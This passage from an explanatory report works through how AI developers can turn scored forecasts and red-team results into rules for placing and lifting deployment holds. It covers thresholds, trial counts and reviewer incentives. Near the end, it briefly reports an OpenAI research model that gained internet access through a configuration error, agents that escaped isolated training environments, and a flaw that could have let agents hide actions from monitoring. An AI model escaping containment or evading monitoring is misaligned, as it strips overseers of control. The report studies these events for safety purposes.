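The seller should state what free forecasts would have scored on the same questions, including the base rate and any public price at the moment of forecasting. The timing of the price matters: ForecastBench's two prices are ten days apart, and their scores differ by 0.0076, over 40% of the superforecasters' lead. The buyer should also ask whether the forecasts predate the outcomes and whether the forecaster saw the price. The forecasts don't have to beat the free ones on the Brier score, as the comparison of A with B shows.

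About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, and the questions resolved so far are disproportionately short-term. A developer worried about serious incidents needs results on rare events over a period similar to the one it is worried about. It should choose these questions by topic or by forecast, not by outcome.

**Cost at the buyer's own threshold.** A Brier Index isn't enough to calculate this cost. The buyer, here the developer, needs the individual forecasts and outcomes to count the holds and incidents that each forecaster's numbers would have led to at 5%. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that an overconfident forecaster can still have a good Brier score, even though a decision that weighs a probability against costs depends on that probability being right. For this developer, forecasts near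 5% need the most careful checking. If 8% of the candidates forecast at 4% go on to cause incidents, the developer is releasing candidates it should hold.

The buyer also needs a test with enough bad candidates. If B's ten certain candidates are among A's 100, A's saving of 70 units over B has a standard error of about 54 in a test of 1,000 candidates. The developer would need to test about 2,400 candidates, including nearly 50 bad ones, for the saving to reach twice its standard error.

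## Using scored forecasts to place and lift a deployment hold

After choosing a forecaster, a developer still has to turn the forecast into a decision about a particular system. In the release example, the rule is to hold any candidate with more than a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. People can later reinterpret every part of that rule, including what counts as an incident, how bad one would be and which version of the system the forecast was about. The developer should therefore define each part in writing before anyone sees the forecast.

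### What to write down first

A forecast needs a question that later events can settle, such as "If the developer releases candidate 412 to all users on 1 March with the safeguards in the attached plan, will the incident panel confirm by 1 June that it caused a serious incident?" Nothing that happens later will settle the question "Is candidate 412 safe?" The developer attaches a list of what counts as serious and names the panel, which shouldn't include anyone responsible for the release.

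This question can be answered only if the release goes ahead. The developer should add a second question that can be answered by a test with or without a release, such as whether an outside team will get a listed kind of harmful output in 500 independent runs.

The costs and the threshold they imply come next, with a date and the approver's name. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that developers register the harm categories, the harm rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy.

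Some rules also call for a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the margin in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should cover possible changes in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get round. A margin makes sense for risks that the forecast leaves out, but it double-counts any that the forecast already includes. For example, if a 4% forecast already includes these risks, a developer who has halved the threshold to 2.5% loses 1 unit by holding, to avoid an expected loss of 0.8.

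Only then does the reviewer record a probability, along with the date, the version of the candidate and the evidence used.

### Release, limited release or hold

Most developers can also release a system to some users first. Suppose a limited release costs 0.3 units in lost use and cuts the expected loss from a bad candidate from 20 units to 4. For a candidate with probability *p* of being bad, the expected costs are:

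- 20*p* for a full release,
- 0.3 + 4*p* for a limited release,
- 1 for a hold.

A full release has the lowest expected loss when the forecast probability is below about 1.9%, a hold when it is above 17.5%, and a limited release in between. The 900 candidates that forecaster A puts at 0.22% should therefore get a full release. For the 100 at 18%, a hold is only slightly better than a limited release, with an expected loss of 1.00 compared with 1.02.

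What the developer learns from a limited release depends heavily on how the release reduces the loss. If it reduces the damage from each incident to 4 units, every bad candidate still causes an incident and can be identified. If it instead makes an incident a fifth as likely, the expected loss is the same, but four out of five bad candidates would cause no incident during the trial. A candidate with an 18% probability of being bad would still have a 15% probability after an uneventful trial.

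Who gets access first can also matter. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new system helps defenders find and patch software flaws and helps attackers exploit them. If both sides get the system on the same day, attackers keep their existing advantage of needing fewer steps. If defenders get it first, they can patch while attackers are still using the previous generation. The laboratory decides how long this head start lasts by weighing the defenders' gain against the losses from delaying the public release. In the model, some early access for defenders is best for both them and the laboratory.

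That result held across the range of capability estimates the researchers tried, but those estimates came from a panel of language models. The result is a reason to consider giving defenders access first to systems with cyber capabilities, but it doesn't establish how long they should have it before others do.

### How long to hold

The release example treats a hold as a single loss of 1 unit. In practice, losses from delay build up over time, and a hold prevents an incident only if someone uses the time to find or fix the fault.

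Suppose the developer tests one of A's candidates at 18% with 100 independent runs each week. A bad candidate has a 1% chance of failing each run, and a good one never fails. If a run fails, the developer stops testing and holds the candidate for the usual 1 unit. If every run is clean for a set number of weeks, the developer releases the candidate.

| Clean weeks required | Chance of an incident on release | Expected cost at 0.1 units a week | Expected cost if the weekly cost starts at 0.1 and doubles |
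|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (release now) | 18% | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.14% | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| Hold without testing | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If delay causes a steady loss of 0.1 units a week, the developer should require four clean weeks. If the weekly loss doubles every week, two clean weeks is best, and testing then reduces the loss by less than 0.1 units compared with an outright hold.

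One week of testing is worse than none, because no result would change the decision. Even after a clean week the candidate is still at 7.4%, so a developer with time for only one week should hold it whatever the test shows.

The delay so far is not a reason to extend or lift the hold. After four clean weeks, the remaining risk that the candidate is bad is 0.39%. If it is bad, a fifth week has a 63% chance of catching it, which would save 19 units. The expected saving is therefore 0.047 units, less than the 0.1 units lost by holding for another week.

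### How much a clean test proves

The developer should also state in advance what evidence would lift the hold. Kaur derives a rule for this from the costs. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*, which is the decision threshold written as odds. A test multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, here the probability of the result for an unsafe model divided by its probability for a safe one. So a clean result justifies release if

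likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × odds before the test).

If the odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the ratio must be 1/100 or lower, which means the clean test has to shift the odds by a factor of at least 100.

The number of trials this takes depends on what "safe" means. Say an unsafe model gives a harmful output in 1% of trials. It then stays clean for *n* trials with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. If a safe model never gives a harmful output, it always stays clean, and the likelihood ratio is simply 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 1/100 at

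*n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 = 458.2,

so the developer needs 459 clean trials.

Kaur asks for at least 915. The difference comes from an assumption that an acceptable model still gives harmful outputs at half the unsafe rate, or 0.5%, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio becomes (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, which falls much more slowly and reaches 1/100 at *n* = 914.1. (The paper also contains the figure 458, which looks like the simple answer but is the number of trials for a tenfold shift under the half-rate assumption.)

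Under the half-rate assumption, an acceptable model gives harmful outputs in 0.5% of trials, so it has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 trials without one. A developer who required zero harmful outputs would therefore keep holding 99% of the models it considers acceptable. The 915 figure describes how strong the evidence from a clean result would be, not how likely a good model is to produce one.

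Under the same assumption, a single harmful output in 915 trials would still shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of about 50, because an unsafe model would produce about nine on average. If a safe model is instead defined as one that never gives a harmful output, a single one rules out safety. The developer has to choose between these definitions before testing. If it tolerates a rate of 0.5%, it should run a longer test that allows some failures. For example, passing a test of 2,855 trials with at most 14 harmful outputs is at least as strong evidence as 915 clean trials, and an acceptable model would pass a little over half the time.

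Rarer harms need far more trials. Under Kaur's assumptions, the number needed rises from 915 to 9,204 at a harm rate of 0.1% and to 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper's audit has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The trials also have to be independent, but test prompts often come in families built from one template. If each family has ten prompts and the correlation between responses within it is 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9. The developer would then need about 1,740 prompts to match 915 independent ones.

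An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial, but that trial can be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being safe, and three independent failures shift them by a factor of more than 700. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, the developer would need 12 failures to reach a factor of 100. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore no use unless the developer also knows the rate against safe ones. To measure the rate against unsafe models, the testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability.

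Running more clean trials doesn't help if the test prompts differ from the requests that matter. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known test sets were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test sets differ from real attacks.

In the release example, a miss counts 19 times as much as a needless hold, so *L* is 19. A candidate with an 18% chance of being bad has odds of 18/82, which must fall by a factor of about 4.2, to 1/19, before the hold is lifted. That takes 143 clean trials if a bad candidate fails 1% of trials and a good one never fails, or 284 if a good one fails half as often as a bad one.

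The developer must count every attempt. A bad candidate gets through 143 trials cleanly 24% of the time, but if the developer repeats the test up to five times and reports only a clean run, that chance rises to 74%. If engineers fix a fault, they must retest on prompts they haven't seen, because a clean result on the same prompts may show only that the fix works on those prompts.

### A hold hides the outcome

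If the developer follows A's forecasts, it sees outcomes for the 900 candidates it releases but not for the 100 it holds. Its records would look the same if only two of the held candidates were bad instead of 18, although it would then have given up 100 units to prevent a loss of 40.

Filling in the missing outcomes by assumption doesn't work. Counting every held candidate as harmless gives A a Brier score of 0.0052, far better than the true 0.0168. But a reviewer who gave all 1,000 candidates a probability of 0.22% would look even better, with a score of about 0.002. Counting every held candidate as bad would make every alarm correct by definition.

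Leaving held candidates out of the score is more honest, but it breaks the incentive to report truthfully. A reviewer who believes a candidate has a 4% chance of being bad expects a squared-error penalty of 0.038 if the developer releases it. If the reviewer reports 6% instead, the candidate is held and the forecast is never scored. The Brier score is strictly proper when the outcome is always observed, but here the forecast affects whether it is observed.

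*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes the same problem in a hiring decision. A manager uses two markets to estimate the chance that each of two software developers, Ann and Bob, would finish a project on time, and will hire the one with the better chance. The markets estimate 60% for Ann and 80% for Bob. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, so the expert can earn money only by improving Ann's forecast, and only if the manager hires her. The expert therefore reports 70% for Ann and a false figure below 70% for Bob. The manager hires Ann, nobody tests the forecast about Bob, and the expert is paid for improving Ann's.

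Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best policy for every expert in such a market. Chen and colleagues extended this to any decision rule that can rule out an action. Honest reporting is the single best policy only if every action always has some chance of being taken.

They consider two experts who disagree only about an action that has no chance of being taken. No outcome will bear on their disagreement, so both would expect the same score from any given report. If a rule gave the first expert a strictly higher expected score for reporting honestly than for giving the second expert's report, the second expert would also expect to score higher by giving the first expert's report, which the second expert believes is false.

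They also show how to restore the incentive. The decision-maker picks an action at random, with a known probability for each, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an action with a 10% chance is therefore multiplied by ten when that action is taken, so on average every forecast counts in full.

The result applies to eliciting a probability for every action. Othman and Sandholm showed that a decision-maker who only needs to know the best action can get a single expert to reveal it without randomising the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also lists recommendations from one expert as an alternative to a market. In the release example, the developer could charge the reviewer 5% of the actual loss from the decision. The charge would be 0.05 units for a hold, 1 unit for an incident and nothing for an uneventful release. The reviewer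 then prefers a hold exactly when they believe the chance of an incident is above 5%. The developer doesn't need to know what held candidates would have done, but learns only whether the reviewer's estimate is above or below 5%.

### What it costs to see more outcomes

The developer could apply the randomising scheme to A's 100 risky candidates by releasing each with 10% probability. On average it would release ten, of which 1.8 would cause incidents. Each release has an expected loss of 3.6 units, compared with 1 for a hold, so the scheme adds 26 units to A's total of 140. The developer doesn't need to hold safe candidates at random, because in this example a held candidate never causes an incident.

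Ten outcomes provide little information for that extra cost. If 18% of the candidates are bad, an estimate of that rate from ten outcomes has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Cutting the release probability to 1% reduces the expected extra cost to 2.6 units, but the scores are then multiplied by 100. One incident after a forecast of 18% would give the reviewer a penalty of 67, four times A's total squared error on all 1,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

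They also concede that a promise to randomise is "simply not credible behavior", since managers prefer to hire the faster developer. The objection is much stronger for a deployment hold, because the developer would be releasing systems it believes to be dangerous in order to check a forecast, and the people harmed would mostly be outsiders who hadn't agreed to it.

Random release is easier to defend for candidates close to the threshold. At 6%, the expected loss is 1.2 units for a release and 1 for a hold, so observing each outcome adds 0.2 units of expected loss. These outcomes help check the forecasts where a small error changes the decision. Forecasters' incentives would still fail for candidates further above the threshold. If an incident could be ruinous, the developer shouldn't randomise.

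A limited release is often the better substitute. Using the losses given earlier, a limited release for all 100 of A's risky candidates loses 102 units, only 2 more than holding them. If incidents stay visible but do less damage, the developer observes 100 outcomes for those 2 units, compared with ten outcomes for 26 units under the random scheme. If the limits make incidents rarer instead, most of that advantage disappears. Early users also differ from later ones. When trusted security teams get a model first, their experience can reveal accidents, but it is weak evidence of whether criminals would misuse the model.

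Test results arrive soonest and don't require a release. A reviewer can forecast how many of 500 test runs will fail, and the developer can score that forecast for every candidate, whether or not it is held. The score measures skill at predicting tests, and it supports the reviewer's release forecasts only to the extent that test failures correlate with incidents. The developer can check that correlation only on candidates it has released. Even so, if a reviewer predicts tests badly, the developer has reason to doubt their release forecasts too.

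### Pressure on the numbers

A reviewer who knows that the threshold is 5% and wants the release to go ahead can report 4.9%. A strictly proper score does little to discourage this. If the reviewer believes the probability is 6%, reporting 4.9% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001, which almost any bonus for shipping on time would outweigh. The same report worsens it by 0.017 if the reviewer believes the probability is 18%.

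The developer releases these candidates, so it can observe their outcomes. If 100 candidates are each reported at 4.9%, it should expect about five incidents, give or take two. A true chance of 18% would produce about 18 incidents, making the problem obvious, but a true chance of 6% would produce about six, and no test could detect the difference. Many forecasts between 4% and 5% with very few between 5% and 6% would be another warning sign. Forecasts pushed above the threshold leave no such evidence, because the developer doesn't observe outcomes for candidates it holds.

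The developer can avoid some of this by hiding the threshold from the reviewer until the forecast is on record. That protects the forecast, but someone can still change the threshold afterward. If the reviewer reports 7%, a manager can lower the loss assigned to an incident from 20 units to 14, which raises the threshold to 7.1% and allows the candidate to be deployed. Under Kaur's rule, someone can also change the starting odds after the test. Changing them from even to 1 in 10 cuts the requirement from 915 clean trials to 458.

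The losses assigned to wrong decisions sometimes change for good reasons, for example when a new safeguard would limit the damage. The developer should record the old and new figures together, along with the decision each would have led to, and apply the new ones to every candidate still awaiting a decision. Reviewers should be suspicious of a revision that changes the decision from hold to deploy for only one candidate.

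Reviewers who work for the developer have a stake in the release, and no score measures that stake. In theory the developer could offset it exactly with a payment, but it would have to know how large the stake is, and career prospects are hard to put a dollar value on. Kaur thinks that independent evaluation is the only remedy for this conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should also judge whether the test could support the claim. Independent evaluators matter just as much when the panel decides whether something counts as an incident.

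### When to believe that the forecasters' ranking has reversed

A developer may find that the forecaster with the best score isn't the one whose forecasts lead to the cheapest holds. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, proposes a protocol for deciding when such a reversal is well enough established to report. It covers one cause in particular, the cost of switching back and forth between actions, which Kim calls friction. A reversal earns a certificate only if it passes these checks:

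1. The same forecaster wins on score and on decisions when switching is free.
2. A different forecaster wins on decisions once switching has a cost.
3. The result isn't a near-tie.
4. A cautious confidence interval for the loss excludes zero.
5. The reversal recurs across enough repeated runs or splits of the data.

In one set of hourly traffic data, models forecast the risk for each hour, and a fixed rule issued alerts for the 249 highest-risk hours. A model that reacted quickly to recent changes had the best forecast score, and it also led to the best decisions when there was no penalty for switching alerts on or off. When switching was penalized, a smoother model led to better decisions in all 100 runs, because the reactive model kept changing its alerts.

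Kim then fixed the rules and applied them to 362 combinations of data and settings from 22 real-data candidates, covering subjects such as bike hire, electricity and air quality. None of the 155 apparent reversals was certified. In 96 of them, the winners already differed when switching was free. Of the rest, 2 failed because of near-ties, 32 because the losses were uncertain and 25 because there was too little recurrence.

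This doesn't show that reversals are rare. The comparison of A and B would fail the first check, because A's decisions lose less even without a switching cost, although B has the better score. Kim excludes such cases because friction didn't cause the reversal, but a developer still loses the same 70 units. Small samples also explain some of the refusals. When Kim cut the certified traffic case to 20 runs or fewer, it was no longer certified either.

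Kim calls the protocol "fail-closed", which could mislead someone working on deployment holds. A fail-closed hold would delay a system's release until the evidence arrived. When evidence is missing, Kim's protocol withholds only the claim that the top-scoring forecaster is the wrong one to follow. Kim states that lacking a certificate doesn't make a case safe. A developer who took "no certified reversal" as permission to trust the leaderboard and release the system would be releasing it without the evidence a fail-closed hold requires.

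The traffic case suggests using a lower threshold for lifting a hold than for placing one, say 3% and 5%. With a single threshold of 5%, the developer would place and lift the hold repeatedly as the forecast drifted between 4.8% and 5.2%, and each restart causes some loss. In a small simulated task, Kim found that picking the forecaster with the best score led to a smaller loss under a two-threshold rule than under a single threshold (0.022 against 0.057 when switching was penalized most heavily).

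### Holds and thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

Large developers publish thresholds based on what a model can do, which differ from the 5% rule. Landolt and colleagues describe OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as setting capability thresholds, at which deployment requires more safeguards or must not go ahead. To get from a capability threshold to the 5% rule, a developer would also need to know the probability that someone uses the capability to cause an incident despite the safeguards, and how much harm that incident would do.

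Ziosi and colleagues find that developers apply these thresholds in different ways. Some, such as Meta, stop a release or further development when a threshold is crossed, while OpenAI and Anthropic put specific safeguards in place. Many developers leave out the safety margins that regulators ask for. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

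Some researchers want developers to go further and write a safety case, a document arguing that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment period is below an acceptable level. The forecast and the threshold would then be in the same units. Ziosi and colleagues say that a few developers, including Anthropic, have begun to use safety cases, but only for particular risks. They also warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of security.

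Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview in stages. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release, which fits their argument for giving defenders a head start. This example doesn't show what probability or loss, if any, Anthropic had in mind, or whether anyone scored a forecast of the effects of an immediate public release.

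OpenAI's hold in September 2026 applied to training, not to a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation, and teams of OpenAI's own AI agents that tried to break out of them. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

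OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. In Kaur's terms, the agents' success is useful evidence about the test, because it shows that the search can find real faults. The evidence for lifting the hold would be a new search that found nothing after the fixes, and an estimate of how often such a search misses a fault. The news report doesn't mention a repeat search, a scored forecast, or a threshold, probability or cost for the pause. OpenAI may have used any of these internally, and the pause is not evidence either way.

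Outside checks were also incomplete. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

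Readers of such disclosures usually can't do the calculation themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older system, shows why this dependence matters. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate that users would experience.
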